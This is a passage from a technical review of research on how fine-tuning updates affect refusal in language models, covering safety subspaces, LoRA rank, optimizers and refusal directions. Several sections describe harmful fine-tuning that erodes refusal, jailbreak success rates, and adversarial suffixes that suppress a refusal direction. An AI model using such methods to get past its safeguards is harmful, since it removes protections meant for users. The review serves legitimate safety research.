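This is evidence against a large shared region that only safety-related training changes, but weaker evidence about what the shared directions do. The mathematics and harmful updates came from short runs with the same starting checkpoint and training settings, so they may resemble each other whatever their data. Meta and Alibaba produced the alignment updates in separate, much larger runs. The shared setup can't explain why the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one, but the mathematics run used five times as many examples,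 which might explain it. The overlaps appear only in plots, so the size of the differences is also hard to judge.

A more basic limit is that the measure compares only write directions. The updates uaᵀ and ubᵀ, where a responds to equations and b to requests for weapons, have an overlap of 1, although they never act on the same input. In the small models of Jain and colleagues, the safety update stood out mostly by which inputs it acted on, and a write-side projection can't use that information. CSULoRA's two-sided projection could, which might be one reason it did better than Safe LoRA on Llama-3.2-3B. With Safe LoRA, that model still answered 62.1% of harmful prompts.

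### Could shrinkage explain the defences?

The simplest explanation that doesn't require a safety subspace is that refusal returns once the harmful update is small enough. Lee and colleagues compared a projection like Safe LoRA's with a norm-matched control, and shrinking the update alone restored a substantial part of Llama's refusal.

Shrinking the whole update can also preserve task performance, because accuracy and refusal may respond differently to the update's size. If half the update is enough to learn most of the task but not enough to lose refusal, then halving it will look selective even though it shrinks every direction equally. CSULoRA's result on Gemma, with much less harm and no loss in instruction following, would fit this explanation as well as it fits a safety subspace.

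Other results in *CSULoRA* suggest that the amount removed matters a great deal. With the same threshold, Safe LoRA did badly on Llama but cut the share of harmful prompts answered on Gemma to 4.0%. With a lower threshold, it projected very few matrices, and the models behaved much like the unprotected ones. It would help to know how much of the update's norm remained in each case.

*LSSF* offers the best evidence that projecting an update onto a subspace does more than change the update's size. In one experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreaks raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.87 to 0.98 but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the projected part of the update to the original model gave the same refusal rate as the full update and an instruction-following score of 81.9. A method that drops random entries of the update scored only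 45.9 on that test.

Like the random-dropping control in the work of Wu and colleagues, that method doesn't test the effect of shrinking the whole update. Multiplying the update by, say, 0.3 might also preserve instruction following, but the paper doesn't report trying it. In its ablations, refusal fell when LSSF kept a smaller subspace, and enlarging the remaining leading directions restored it, which shows that size matters too.

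The LoX experiments provide some evidence against a pure shrinkage account. Enlarging the top 100 directions of an alignment update protected refusal far better than enlarging the whole update did. This suggests that the leading directions can matter in ways that overall size doesn't capture, but it doesn't show that they matter only for refusal.

### A specific direction inside a shared subspace

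Two kinds of training can share a subspace and still differ along one direction within it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* accepts that the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues controls refusal, but claims that such directions don't form a stable region of the weights that one can edit without affecting other abilities.

The paper's measurements would probably miss a one-dimensional effect. The smallest subspace it tests is 1% of the full rank, or about 40 directions in a matrix of rank 4,096. If two updates shared exactly one direction and were otherwise unrelated, that direction would add at most 1/40 (0.025) to the overlap, or 0.0025 if each subspace had 400 directions. The paper also finds that the main subspaces of activations on harmful prompts and on mathematics problems overlap. A refusal direction could still exist, because one direction among hundreds can separate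 two sets of prompts whose activations otherwise vary in the same ways.

SPECTRA gives some idea of whether the refusal direction or the subspace makes the model more resistant to jailbreaks. On a medical version of Llama-2, adding the refusal direction without any subspace reduced the success rate of an optimized jailbreak from 31% to 4%. The full method, with the subspace and larger values of α, reduced it to 6%. For another attack, which manipulates how the model samples its words, the success rate fell from 18.4% to 10.8% without the subspace and to 9.6% with it. The subspace keeps between half and three quarters of the full rank, so it can't exclude much.

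Chhabra and colleagues use the subspace mainly to protect harmless requests. SPECTRA changed the false refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions by −0.8 to +1.3 points, while ROSI raised it by 5.7 to 9.5 points. But they don't report false refusals for the version without the subspace, so the selectivity could come from the refusal direction itself rather than the subspace, as suggested earlier for ROSI.

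Finding a direction in the activations that is specific to refusal still doesn't show that the update has one too. Chhabra and colleagues measured how strongly one layer of the medical model wrote along the refusal direction on harmful prompts, and found that fine-tuning had weakened this by roughly a quarter. Almost all of the loss came from the layer's inputs, which earlier layers had altered, rather than from changes to its own output weights. Harmful updates also write mostly along other directions, as noted earlier. A filter built around the refusal direction could therefore miss the weight changes that weaken refusal, even if that direction is entirely specific to refusal.

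## How much of the low rank comes from the adapter and the optimizer?

Different training methods can produce updates of very different rank on the same task. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model with a width of 768, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task unrelated to refusal. Full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy, and its updates had an entropy-based effective rank above 400. A rank-1 adapter reached 86.8%. The accuracies differ by less than a point, so the difference in rank comes almost entirely from the training method.

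The most obvious way a method affects the update's rank is by capping it at r, but there are others. Writing the update as a product BA changes how its directions grow during training, similar training replies give similar gradients, and different optimizers turn the same gradient into different steps.

### The first step of an adapter

Let G be the gradient for a weight matrix. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by −ηG. In an adapter, the gradient for A is zero at the first step because B starts at zero, so only B moves. As Shuttleworth and colleagues derive, the update after this step is

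ΔW = −η (α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀,

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The matrix A₀ᵀA₀ has rank r, so the first update is a random sketch of the gradient.

Suppose the gradient is a single term gxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the error at its output. Full fine-tuning then writes along g and reads along x. The adapter also writes along g, but it reads along A₀ᵀA₀x, which is roughly the projection of x onto r random directions. With 4,096 inputs, the cosine between this vector and x is about √(16/4,096) = 1/16 for r = 16 and about 1/64 for r = 1. The adapter's read direction therefore depends mostly on the random initialization at first, although its write direction depends on the data from the start.

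Later steps also train A, which turns its rows towards inputs that matter. If the two factors change by δB and δA, their product changes by approximately δB A + B δA. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) uses this formula to measure the rank of single training steps. The change from one step can have a rank of up to 2r, although the total update never has a rank above r.

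### Strong directions grow faster in a product

If the gradient stays constant and has two directions, one twice as strong as the other, full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent keeps the update's two singular values at a ratio of 2 to 1 throughout training.

In an adapter, the growth of B depends on the size of A and the other way round. If the rows of A line up with the gradient's read directions and start with length a₀, a direction of gradient strength s has this singular value after training time t (leaving out α/r):

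½ a₀² sinh(2st).

At first this is proportional to s, but later it grows exponentially. For two directions with s = 2 and s = 1, the ratio reaches 7.5 to 1 by t = 1, and the stronger direction's share of the energy rises from 80% to 98%. The effect is probably weaker in practice, because real gradients shrink as the model learns and Adam, the usual optimizer for fine-tuning, rescales them.

Some evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, tracked the largest singular value as a share of the sum of all singular values. The share rose during training, and it rose higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Part of that gap comes from LoRA's cap on rank, because a rank-16 adapter with equal nonzero singular values has a share of 1/16,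 while a full 4,096-wide update with equal singular values has a share of 1/4,096. But the cap alone doesn't explain why the share kept rising.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested the effect of multiplying B and A by fixing A, with all its singular values equal to 1, and training only B. This greatly reduced the number of new dominant directions in the tuned weights. They argue that multiplying two matrices exaggerates the differences between their singular values. If A and B each have singular values of 2 and 1 and their directions line up, the product has singular values of 4 and 1, and the stable rank falls from 1.25 to 1.06.

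The constant α also affects the effective rank of the update. A rank-768 adapter for RoBERTa could in principle change every direction of a 768-wide matrix. Its updates had an effective rank above 100 when α was twice the rank, but below 50 when α was fixed at 8. At rank 64, the smaller α also gave a lower effective rank, and accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 87.2% for the larger α. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also kept α fixed when they compared refusal adapters of different ranks, so their higher-rank adapters may not have used all of their available rank.

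### New directions in the tuned weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning also have different effects on the singular vectors of the complete weight matrix, W₀ + ΔW. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector of this matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original W₀ is below a chosen threshold. They checked the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix. LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

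Concentration alone could produce much of this difference. For a given Frobenius norm, an update's largest singular value is inversely proportional to the square root of its stable rank. An update with a stable rank of 2 therefore has a largest singular value five times that of an update with the same norm and a stable rank of 50, and is much more likely to displace one of the leading directions of W₀.

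An intruder can also lie entirely in the space that some of the original singular vectors already span. For example, an equal mixture of 100 of them has a cosine of only 0.1 with each, so it counts as an intruder.

The intruders mattered little for the trained task. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size lowered accuracy by 0.1%. It also undid a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pre-training text. Higher learning rates produced more intruders at similar accuracy. These models were trained for classification, mathematics, code and instruction following, so the same might not hold for refusal. Still, a dominant direction in an adapter can be partly a by-product of training, and its size doesn't show how much the task depends on it.

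### Similar replies produce few directions

Some of the low rank comes from the training examples, even when no adapter limits the rank. Each token contributes one term gᵢxᵢᵀ to the gradient, where xᵢ is the input and gᵢ is the error at that token. The similarity between these terms usually limits the effective rank more than their number does.

Take 100 terms of equal size. If every pair of errors has a cosine of c_g and every pair of inputs has a cosine of c_x, the largest singular direction of the sum has an energy share of

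(1 + 99c_g)(1 + 99c_x) / (100 + 9,900 c_g c_x).

This share is 1% when both cosines are 0 and 60% when both are 0.1. It is 80% when the errors have a cosine of 0.8 and the inputs are unrelated, for the same reason that several narrow detectors with similar outputs can look like one singular direction.

Refusals are likely to produce similar errors. If every training reply opens with "I'm sorry", each example raises the probability of the same first token, and the rest of the stock phrase soon becomes predictable enough to add little to the gradient. The similarity should be clearest in the last layers, because in earlier layers attention also passes errors back to the prompt tokens, which vary much more. Harmful fine-tuning could also produce similar errors if its replies all begin by agreeing to help.

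*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients for refusal, mathematics and code in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. The singular values fell off most sharply for refusal and, as in *Safety at One Shot*, a single refusal example was enough to estimate the main direction. The paper concludes that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace. But worked solutions and database queries vary more than refusals do, which could account for both findings. A useful control would be a set of harmless requests that all receive the same reply. If its gradients had equally low rank, the result would be due to repeated text rather than safety.

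Uniform replies don't guarantee a low-rank update at the end of training, as the fully fine-tuned refusal model of Xue and Mirzasoleiman shows.

### What three optimizers do to the same gradient

Plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to the gradient G, so the step has the same rank as G. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, entry by entry, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. At the first step, both averages come from a single gradient, so Adam divides each entry by its own absolute value. This leaves only the sign of each entry of G, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero.

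Muon, a newer optimizer, works on the matrix as a whole. It keeps the singular vectors of the averaged gradient and sets every nonzero singular value to 1 (*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, 2026). In practice it approximates this without computing an SVD, by repeatedly applying a polynomial to the matrix that pushes the singular values towards 1.

The table gives the stable rank of the first step for three gradients that differ only in their last entry.

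| Gradient (rows) | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) and (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2) and (2, 0.9) | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 2) and (2, −1) | 1.13 | 2 | 2 |

The first gradient has rank 1, and so does Adam's step, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs. The second gradient has an extra, weak direction with a singular value of 0.08, compared with 4.98 for the main one. This direction changes no signs, so it disappears from Adam's step, but Muon makes it as strong as the main direction. In the third gradient, one sign flips, which gives Adam's step two equally strong directions.

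Taking the signs of a large matrix's entries usually raises its algebraic rank a great deal but its stable rank only a little. For a large gradient made of two equally strong random directions, the matrix of signs has close to full rank, but two directions still hold 8/π², or 81%, of its energy, and the stable rank rises only from 2 to π²/4, about 2.5. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) remarks that AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, has to build a matrix out of many low-rank steps, while Muon writes a full-rank matrix in one. The sign example helps explain how Adam's steps can be called low-rank, since a few directions hold most of their energy even though their algebraic rank is high.

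The optimizer can also change an update's direction without changing its rank. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, solved a small case in which a matrix starts at zero and has to learn to turn one input x into one output y. A simplified Adam that uses only signs converges to

W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x. A simplified Muon converges to

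W = y xᵀ / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x.

Both solutions have rank 1 and give exactly y for the training input, but their read directions differ. If x = (4, 1), the first solution's read direction is (1, 1) and the second's is (4, 1). Given a new input (0, 1), the first produces 0.2y and the second about 0.06y. When x has many Gaussian entries, the two read directions are about 37 degrees apart. The optimizer alone could therefore have caused a 37-degree angle between the read vector of a refusal update and the typical activation on harmful requests.

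### Does Muon give higher-rank updates in practice?

We would expect updates from Muon to have a higher rank, but most measurements are of whole weight matrices after pre-training. Qu and colleagues pre-trained two language models with 561 million parameters, and the one trained with Muon had a higher stable rank in its attention matrices. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon preserved stable rank in a small language model while AdamW lost it, but the order reversed in a small image model, so the effect depends on the task as well as the optimizer. The effect could be weaker in a fine-tuning update, because the small directions that Muon enlarges may be mostly noise, which partly cancels over many steps.

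Fine-tuning results suggest that an adapter's cap on rank makes the choice of optimizer matter less. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics problems. With full fine-tuning, Adam reached 61.7% accuracy and Muon 57.4%. With rank-8 adapters, both reached 59.6%. They attribute the gap in full fine-tuning to a mismatch between the optimizers used for pre-training and fine-tuning, since Llama 2 was pre-trained with Adam. In their smaller models, each optimizer did best on the model it had pre-trained. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that the amount of pre-training data also matters. Several recent large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were pre-trained with Muon, so findings about refusal updates in Llama models may not apply to them.

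No published study seems to have changed only the optimizer and measured refusal. Such a study would start from one checkpoint, use the same data and adapter, tune each optimizer's learning rate until the refusal rates matched, and then compare the ranks and directions of the updates. The spread updates that Lee and colleagues measured don't answer this question, because they don't show which spectrum each optimizer would produce by default.

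### Steps, learning rate and weight decay

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing how the optimizer affects refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Dolly data while varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and the number of batches combined in each step. With well-chosen settings, the share of harmful prompts that the model answered without a refusal phrase fell from 15.96% to 4.62%, with similar usefulness. So ordinary training settings can change how much refusal a model loses when it is fine-tuned on the same data.

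A simple model suggests how these settings affect rank. Suppose each step adds the same useful change, of norm s, plus noise of norm n in a fresh random direction. After T steps, the useful part has a norm of sT, while the noise has grown only to about n√T. The useful direction's share of the energy is

T / (T + n²/s²).

If the noise in a step is ten times as large as the useful change, this share is 9% after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and 91% after 1,000. Larger batches reduce the noise, so the share rises sooner. A lower learning rate doesn't change the share at a given step, but the model needs more steps to move the same distance, so its final update should be more concentrated. The growing concentration that Lee and colleagues saw over eight epochs of harmful fine-tuning is consistent with this calculation. But once the model has learned the data, the useful change shrinks while the noise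 continues, so very long training could raise the rank again.

Longer training can erode refusal even when the data is harmless. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for 20 epochs raised the rate to 14.5% with mathematics data and 45.0% with code. Two updates of similar rank but different length can therefore have quite different effects on refusal.

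Kim and colleagues reduced the loss of refusal further, to about 3%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training. The update in the averaged model is a weighted average of the updates at all earlier steps, including the zero update at the start. Averaging therefore makes the update smaller and smooths out changes that appear late or keep reversing. Either effect could protect refusal. Comparing the averaged update with an unaveraged one shrunk to the same norm would help separate them.

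Weight decay tends to raise the rank of the update in full fine-tuning and lower it in LoRA. In full fine-tuning, it shrinks the whole weight matrix slightly at every step, so over T steps it adds roughly −ηλTW₀ to the update, where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and W₀ is the original matrix. With η = 0.00001, λ = 0.1 and T = 1,000, this term is only 0.1% of W₀, but it has the same rank as W₀ whatever the training data.

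In LoRA, weight decay shrinks only A and B. Penalizing ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) has the same effect as penalizing the sum of the singular values of BA. Singular values of 5 and 0 have the same sum of squares as 4 and 3, but they add up to 5 instead of 7, so the penalty favours the more concentrated update. In AdamW this equivalence is only approximate, because the decay is separate from the gradient. Shuttleworth and colleagues used no weight decay for RoBERTa, so weight decay can't explain the high rank of full fine-tuning there.

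### Reinforcement learning and other training methods

Full fine-tuning doesn't always spread an update equally across directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared updates from five ways of training a model to reason. Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger one, and online distillation does this on text that the imitating model wrote. The table's last column gives the accuracy on a mathematics test when each matrix's update keeps only its top direction, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

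| Training | Average norm of update | Top direction's share of norm | Approximate energy share | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 1.3% | 62.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 19.3% | 3.7% | 100% |

Cai and colleagues call the last row "rank-1 dominance", but even there the top direction holds only about 4% of the energy. To get the accuracy figures, they also scaled this direction up to the norm of the whole update before testing it, which ordinary truncation does not do. The scaling makes the direction about five times as strong for reinforcement learning and thirteen times as strong for supervised training. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also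 describes this step.

The rescaling biases the comparison against methods with large updates. It puts the full norm of a supervised update, about a thousand times that of the reinforcement-learning update, into one direction per matrix. The supervised model started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which reached 62% on the same test after only a twentieth of its reinforcement learning. A relative accuracy of 2.5% therefore suggests that the edit broke the model, so it is weak evidence about how many directions supervised training needs. Even when it kept 90% of the directions, the supervised model recovered only 47% of its accuracy. The smallest tenth of the directions normally holds very little energy, so something else may have gone wrong in the reconstruction.

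Cai and colleagues attribute the concentrated updates partly to training on the model's own text and partly to limits on how far the model can move from its starting point. But reinforcement learning also used different data from supervised training, and a learning rate one tenth as high.

Rounding might have affected the smallest update too. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an update with a norm of 0.01 typically changes each entry by 0.0000024. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 0.02 are at least 0.000015 apart. If the saved weights were 16-bit, rounding would have erased many of the changes and made others several times larger.

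Studies also differ on how closely training follows a straight path. This matters because if every training step were identical, the final update would have the same rank as a single step. Cai and colleagues found that the top direction changed almost linearly during reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues fitted straight lines to early checkpoints, but the lines failed to predict more than half of the later parameter changes.

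Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, report much smaller differences between training methods. Supervised training and reinforcement learning both barely changed the singular values of the attention matrices, and they rotated the singular vectors by similar angles. However, the researchers decomposed the complete weight matrices, in which the original weights dominate, so updates with quite different spectra could look similar.

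Differences in training method make it harder to compare the ranks of refusal updates across studies. Perin and colleagues aligned their models with DPO, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman used supervised training, so some of the difference between their updates may come from the training method rather than from how the models refuse.

### Can the spectrum identify the training objective?

If the fine-tuning method fully determined an update, the update's weights would contain no information about what the model had learned. Paul tested this with 38 rank-8 adapters for the query and value matrices of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

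| Group | Adapters | How Paul made them |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised training on preferred replies |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | DPO in favour of the more harmful reply |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | DPO in favour of the less helpful reply |
| Weakened refusal | 6 | Built from activation differences, without training |
| Flattery | 4 | Built from activation differences, without training |
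| Left from earlier work | 4 | DPO |

For each matrix, Paul recorded the update's size, measures of its spectrum's shape (such as stable rank and entropy-based rank), and the cosines between its leading write directions and those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then tested whether simple classifiers could tell the groups apart.

The comparison between the two inverted groups is the most informative, because they shared the same training method and settings. In a preliminary test, the shape of the spectrum separated them perfectly (AUROC 1.00), while size alone gave 0.275. This is suggestive but weak, because the test had only four adapters of one kind and two of the other, and a random ranking would separate them perfectly one time in fifteen.

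The main experiment also reached 1.00, using all the features together. The coefficients of the direction features were about ten times as large as those of the shape features, so most of the information about the objective seems to come from the direction of the updates. The test set for this comparison had five adapters. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and used only 200 training examples each. If adapters with the same objective were trained on the same examples, the classifier might have detected the data sample instead of the objective.

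The classifier that separated healthy from altered adapters also scored 1.00, but it has a more serious problem. Every healthy adapter came from supervised training and none of the altered ones did, so the classifier may have detected only the training method. Healthy adapters trained with DPO on normal preferences would have been a better control.

A classifier trained on the healthy and DPO adapters failed completely on adapters built from activations. It scored every one of them as less altered than every DPO adapter, for which Paul reports an AUROC of 0.00. This is consistent with the spectrum depending heavily on the method, since the constructed updates were effectively rank 1 and the trained ones spread over more directions. But the constructed adapters also made the model produce incoherent text. Llama Guard labeled 99.4% of their replies unsafe, while GPT-4o labeled none of 300 harmful.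 The failure therefore doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a different training method that works.

The link to behaviour is also weaker than the perfect scores suggest. Adapters with inverted harmlessness complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy adapters and 15.3% for those with inverted helpfulness. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, but nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two clusters. Among the adapters with inverted harmlessness, compliance had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the norm of the update alone, and both increased with the number of training steps.

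Paul also compared the weights with the activations. Linear classifiers trained on the activations could identify the objective in every layer, but the cosine between a classifier's direction and a write direction of the updates averaged only 0.015 and never exceeded 0.098. Paul takes this to mean that weights and activations provide independent evidence of the objective. The measured average is about what chance would give, since random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have an average cosine of about 0.014.

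We should also expect chance-level cosines from the model's structure, whatever the updates do. Query and value matrices don't write to the residual stream, so their write directions and the activation directions belong to different spaces. A better test would compare the activation directions with the updates' read directions, which do lie in the residual stream.

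## Does a low-rank update mean that one mechanism changed?

The argument from a low-rank refusal update to a single changed mechanism has four premises:

1. In each matrix, the update has only a few large singular directions.
2. Those directions cause the change in refusal.
3. Each of them is one mechanism.
4. The components in different layers belong to the same mechanism.

Measuring the spectrum tests only the first premise, and a rank-1 adapter satisfies that one automatically.

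Testing the second premise requires two experiments on the same update. If the premise holds, keeping only the largest directions should change refusal about as much as the full update does, and removing them should undo most of the change. So far, the two experiments have been run on different updates. Perin and colleagues kept the largest directions of alignment updates, while Lee and colleagues removed the largest directions of harmful ones. The premise failed in the longer harmful fine-tunes, where the smaller directions still suppressed refusal after the two largest were removed.

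The other two premises are about what the components do, and the singular values don't contain that information.

### Two detectors behind one component

Suppose the inner vector of an MLP block already contains two separate signals, one along a₁ when a request involves weapons and one along a₂ when it involves fraud. The two directions are at right angles and have length one. Before safety training, neither signal affects whether the model refuses. Training then changes the down matrix by

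ΔW = σuvᵀ, with v = (a₁ + a₂)/√2,

where u is a direction in the residual stream that leads to refusal.

A weapons request with a signal of 3 along a₁ now adds 3σ/√2, or about 2.1σ, along u, and so does a fraud request with a signal of 3 along a₂. In the earlier example of two detectors that look like one direction, a small second singular value was a hint of the mixture. Here the rank is exactly 1, so there is no second direction to find. Recording v · x on each prompt doesn't reveal the mixture either, because it is about 2.1 for both requests.

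The model nevertheless has two ways of recognizing harm that share their last step. If later training damaged the weapons signal, the model would answer weapons requests but still refuse fraud requests. Switching off a₁ and a₂ one at a time would reveal the two separate detectors. Switching off the trained component would not, because it would stop both kinds of refusal together. One could reasonably say that "one mechanism changed", since only the connection is new and it is a single thing, but this description leaves open how many detectors the model uses.

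Some evidence suggests that harm detection and refusal are separate in real models. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a separate refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A fine-tuning update could therefore connect an existing harm detector to refusal, or disconnect it, without creating or destroying the detector.

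### One written direction with several readers

The same problem can arise on the output side. Suppose a rank-1 update writes along u, and three later components read the stream along c₁, c₂ and c₃, which are at right angles and have length one. The first makes the opening words of a refusal more likely, the second suppresses technical detail, and the third makes the tone more formal. If

u = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/√3,

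each component receives 1/√3, or about 58%, of whatever the update writes.

The update has rank 1 but three effects, which later training could separate. If later training blocked only the first effect, the model would answer harmful requests politely and vaguely. Phrase matching and a judge such as Llama Guard could then lead to different conclusions about whether the mechanism had survived.

Refusal directions seem to influence the stated reason for a refusal as well as the decision to refuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. Adding the direction for either kind of refusal to the residual stream generally made models refuse more often, though the size of the effect varied between model families. In a matched pair of prompts, the knowledge direction produced more talk of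 not knowing, and the safety direction produced more talk of harm.

But the effect of a direction that combines several features may depend on only one of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a small model's refusal direction into features from a dictionary of 32,768. Several were associated with the wording and tone of refusals, but only one produced the opening token that carried the causal effect, a form of the word "as", which commonly opens refusals such as "As an AI". In this model, the simple account of a single mechanism may be nearly right, although the mechanism seems to have more to do with starting a sentence than with recognizing harm.

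### Do the layers work together?

A rank-1 adapter usually has dozens or hundreds of components, and their singular values don't show how the components are related. Suppose two components are in different layers, and the model refuses whenever the total push towards refusal reaches 1. In one model, each component supplies a push of 1 by itself. In another, the second component supplies the push, but only in response to the first one's output. The updates in both models have rank 1 and could have the same singular values.

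Removing components distinguishes the two models. In the first, removing either component alone changes nothing and removing both stops refusal, while in the second, removing either one stops refusal. A researcher who removed only one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither component in the first model matters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's smallest successful refusal adapter has 16 components, so testing each one alone and every pair would take 16 + 120 = 136 edited models.

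This kind of redundancy does occur. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) searched four models for the smallest set of components through which the refusal direction could act. Steering 28% to 48% of the upstream components reproduced 88% to 101% of the full effect. The remaining components had little effect in two models, but produced 18% of the full effect in Mistral-3.2-Small and 35% in Qwen3-4B.

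Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, found that quite different changes to the weights can produce the same behaviour. They estimated how much each row of a model's weight matrices contributed to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, then set selected rows to zero. Two ways of estimating this contribution selected largely different rows, yet both made models refuse requests about hate and crime without many false refusals. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer did not have this effect. One method worked better for Llama models and the other for Qwen.

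Zeroing row i of W adds −eᵢwᵢᵀ to W, where wᵢ is that row and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This change has rank 1, so zeroing a hundred rows of one matrix normally produces an update of rank 100. Eswar and colleagues describe their edits as one way among many to produce refusal, and do not claim that the selected rows are necessary. A trained adapter may likewise be only one of many updates that produce refusal, and the components it changes may not be necessary.

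### A full-rank update in which one part matters

A high rank doesn't rule out a simple mechanism either. Suppose full fine-tuning changes a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by one useful direction with a singular value of 1, plus random noise with a total norm of 10. The useful direction accounts for only about 1% of the update's squared norm. The update has full rank and a stable rank of about 96, which is at the top of the range that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured for full fine-tuning.

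Suppose a harmful prompt has an input vector of length 64, with a projection of 10 onto the useful read direction v. The useful part adds a vector of length 10 along u, and the noise also adds a vector of length about 10. But the noise points in a random direction, so its projection onto u is about 10/64, or 0.16. A later component that reads u therefore receives about 60 times as much from the useful part as from the noise.

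Truncating this update to rank 1 would preserve its effect on refusal, and removing its top direction would abolish it. The behaviour depends on one direction, even though the stable rank suggests a complicated change. That direction is easy to find here because its singular value is more than three times the largest one in the noise. If harmless training had instead contributed fifty directions with singular values of 2, the direction that affects refusal would rank fifty-first.

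### How many activation directions does refusal use?

The finding that one activation direction controls refusal made it plausible that a low-rank update means one mechanism changed. Arditi and colleagues computed one candidate direction for each layer and each token position after the instruction, and kept the one that worked best. This procedure can show that a single direction is enough to control refusal, but it doesn't include a search for others that would work as well.

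Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did look for others. They used gradient descent to find directions that induce refusal when added and prevent it when removed, while leaving answers to harmless prompts nearly unchanged. They then searched for whole cones of such directions. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles, contains every combination

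λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In the Qwen family, the weakest directions in a cone got worse as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in smaller models.

Orthogonal directions don't necessarily belong to different mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, the activations in later layers also had less of another direction orthogonal to it, because the layers in between are not linear. So they used a stricter test, under which two directions are independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions nearly passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together prevented refusal more often than removing the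 usual single direction.

This is good evidence against a single mechanism, with two reservations. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target replies, as they acknowledge, and generated those replies using the original refusal direction. A gradient search can also find directions that a model rarely uses. To address this second problem, they optimized suffixes for harmful prompts to suppress one of the independent directions, and 36% of the resulting prompts got past refusal. But they also optimized the suffixes to produce a compliant answer, so suppressing that direction may not be why the prompts worked.

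One direction can be enough to control refusal even when several could do so. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimension as the number of directions beyond which adding more does not improve control. For refusal of harmful requests, this number was 1 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, although several different directions worked about equally well. This is consistent with a five-dimensional cone, since any one of the cone's directions can control refusal. When the models were instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five directions did not control refusal reliably.

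*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) offers more support for a single refusal direction. The paper removes the refusal component from vectors that steer other behaviours, so that steering doesn't weaken safety. Removing one dimension worked best. Removing more dimensions damaged the intended behaviour without meaningfully improving safety.

### Refusals for different reasons

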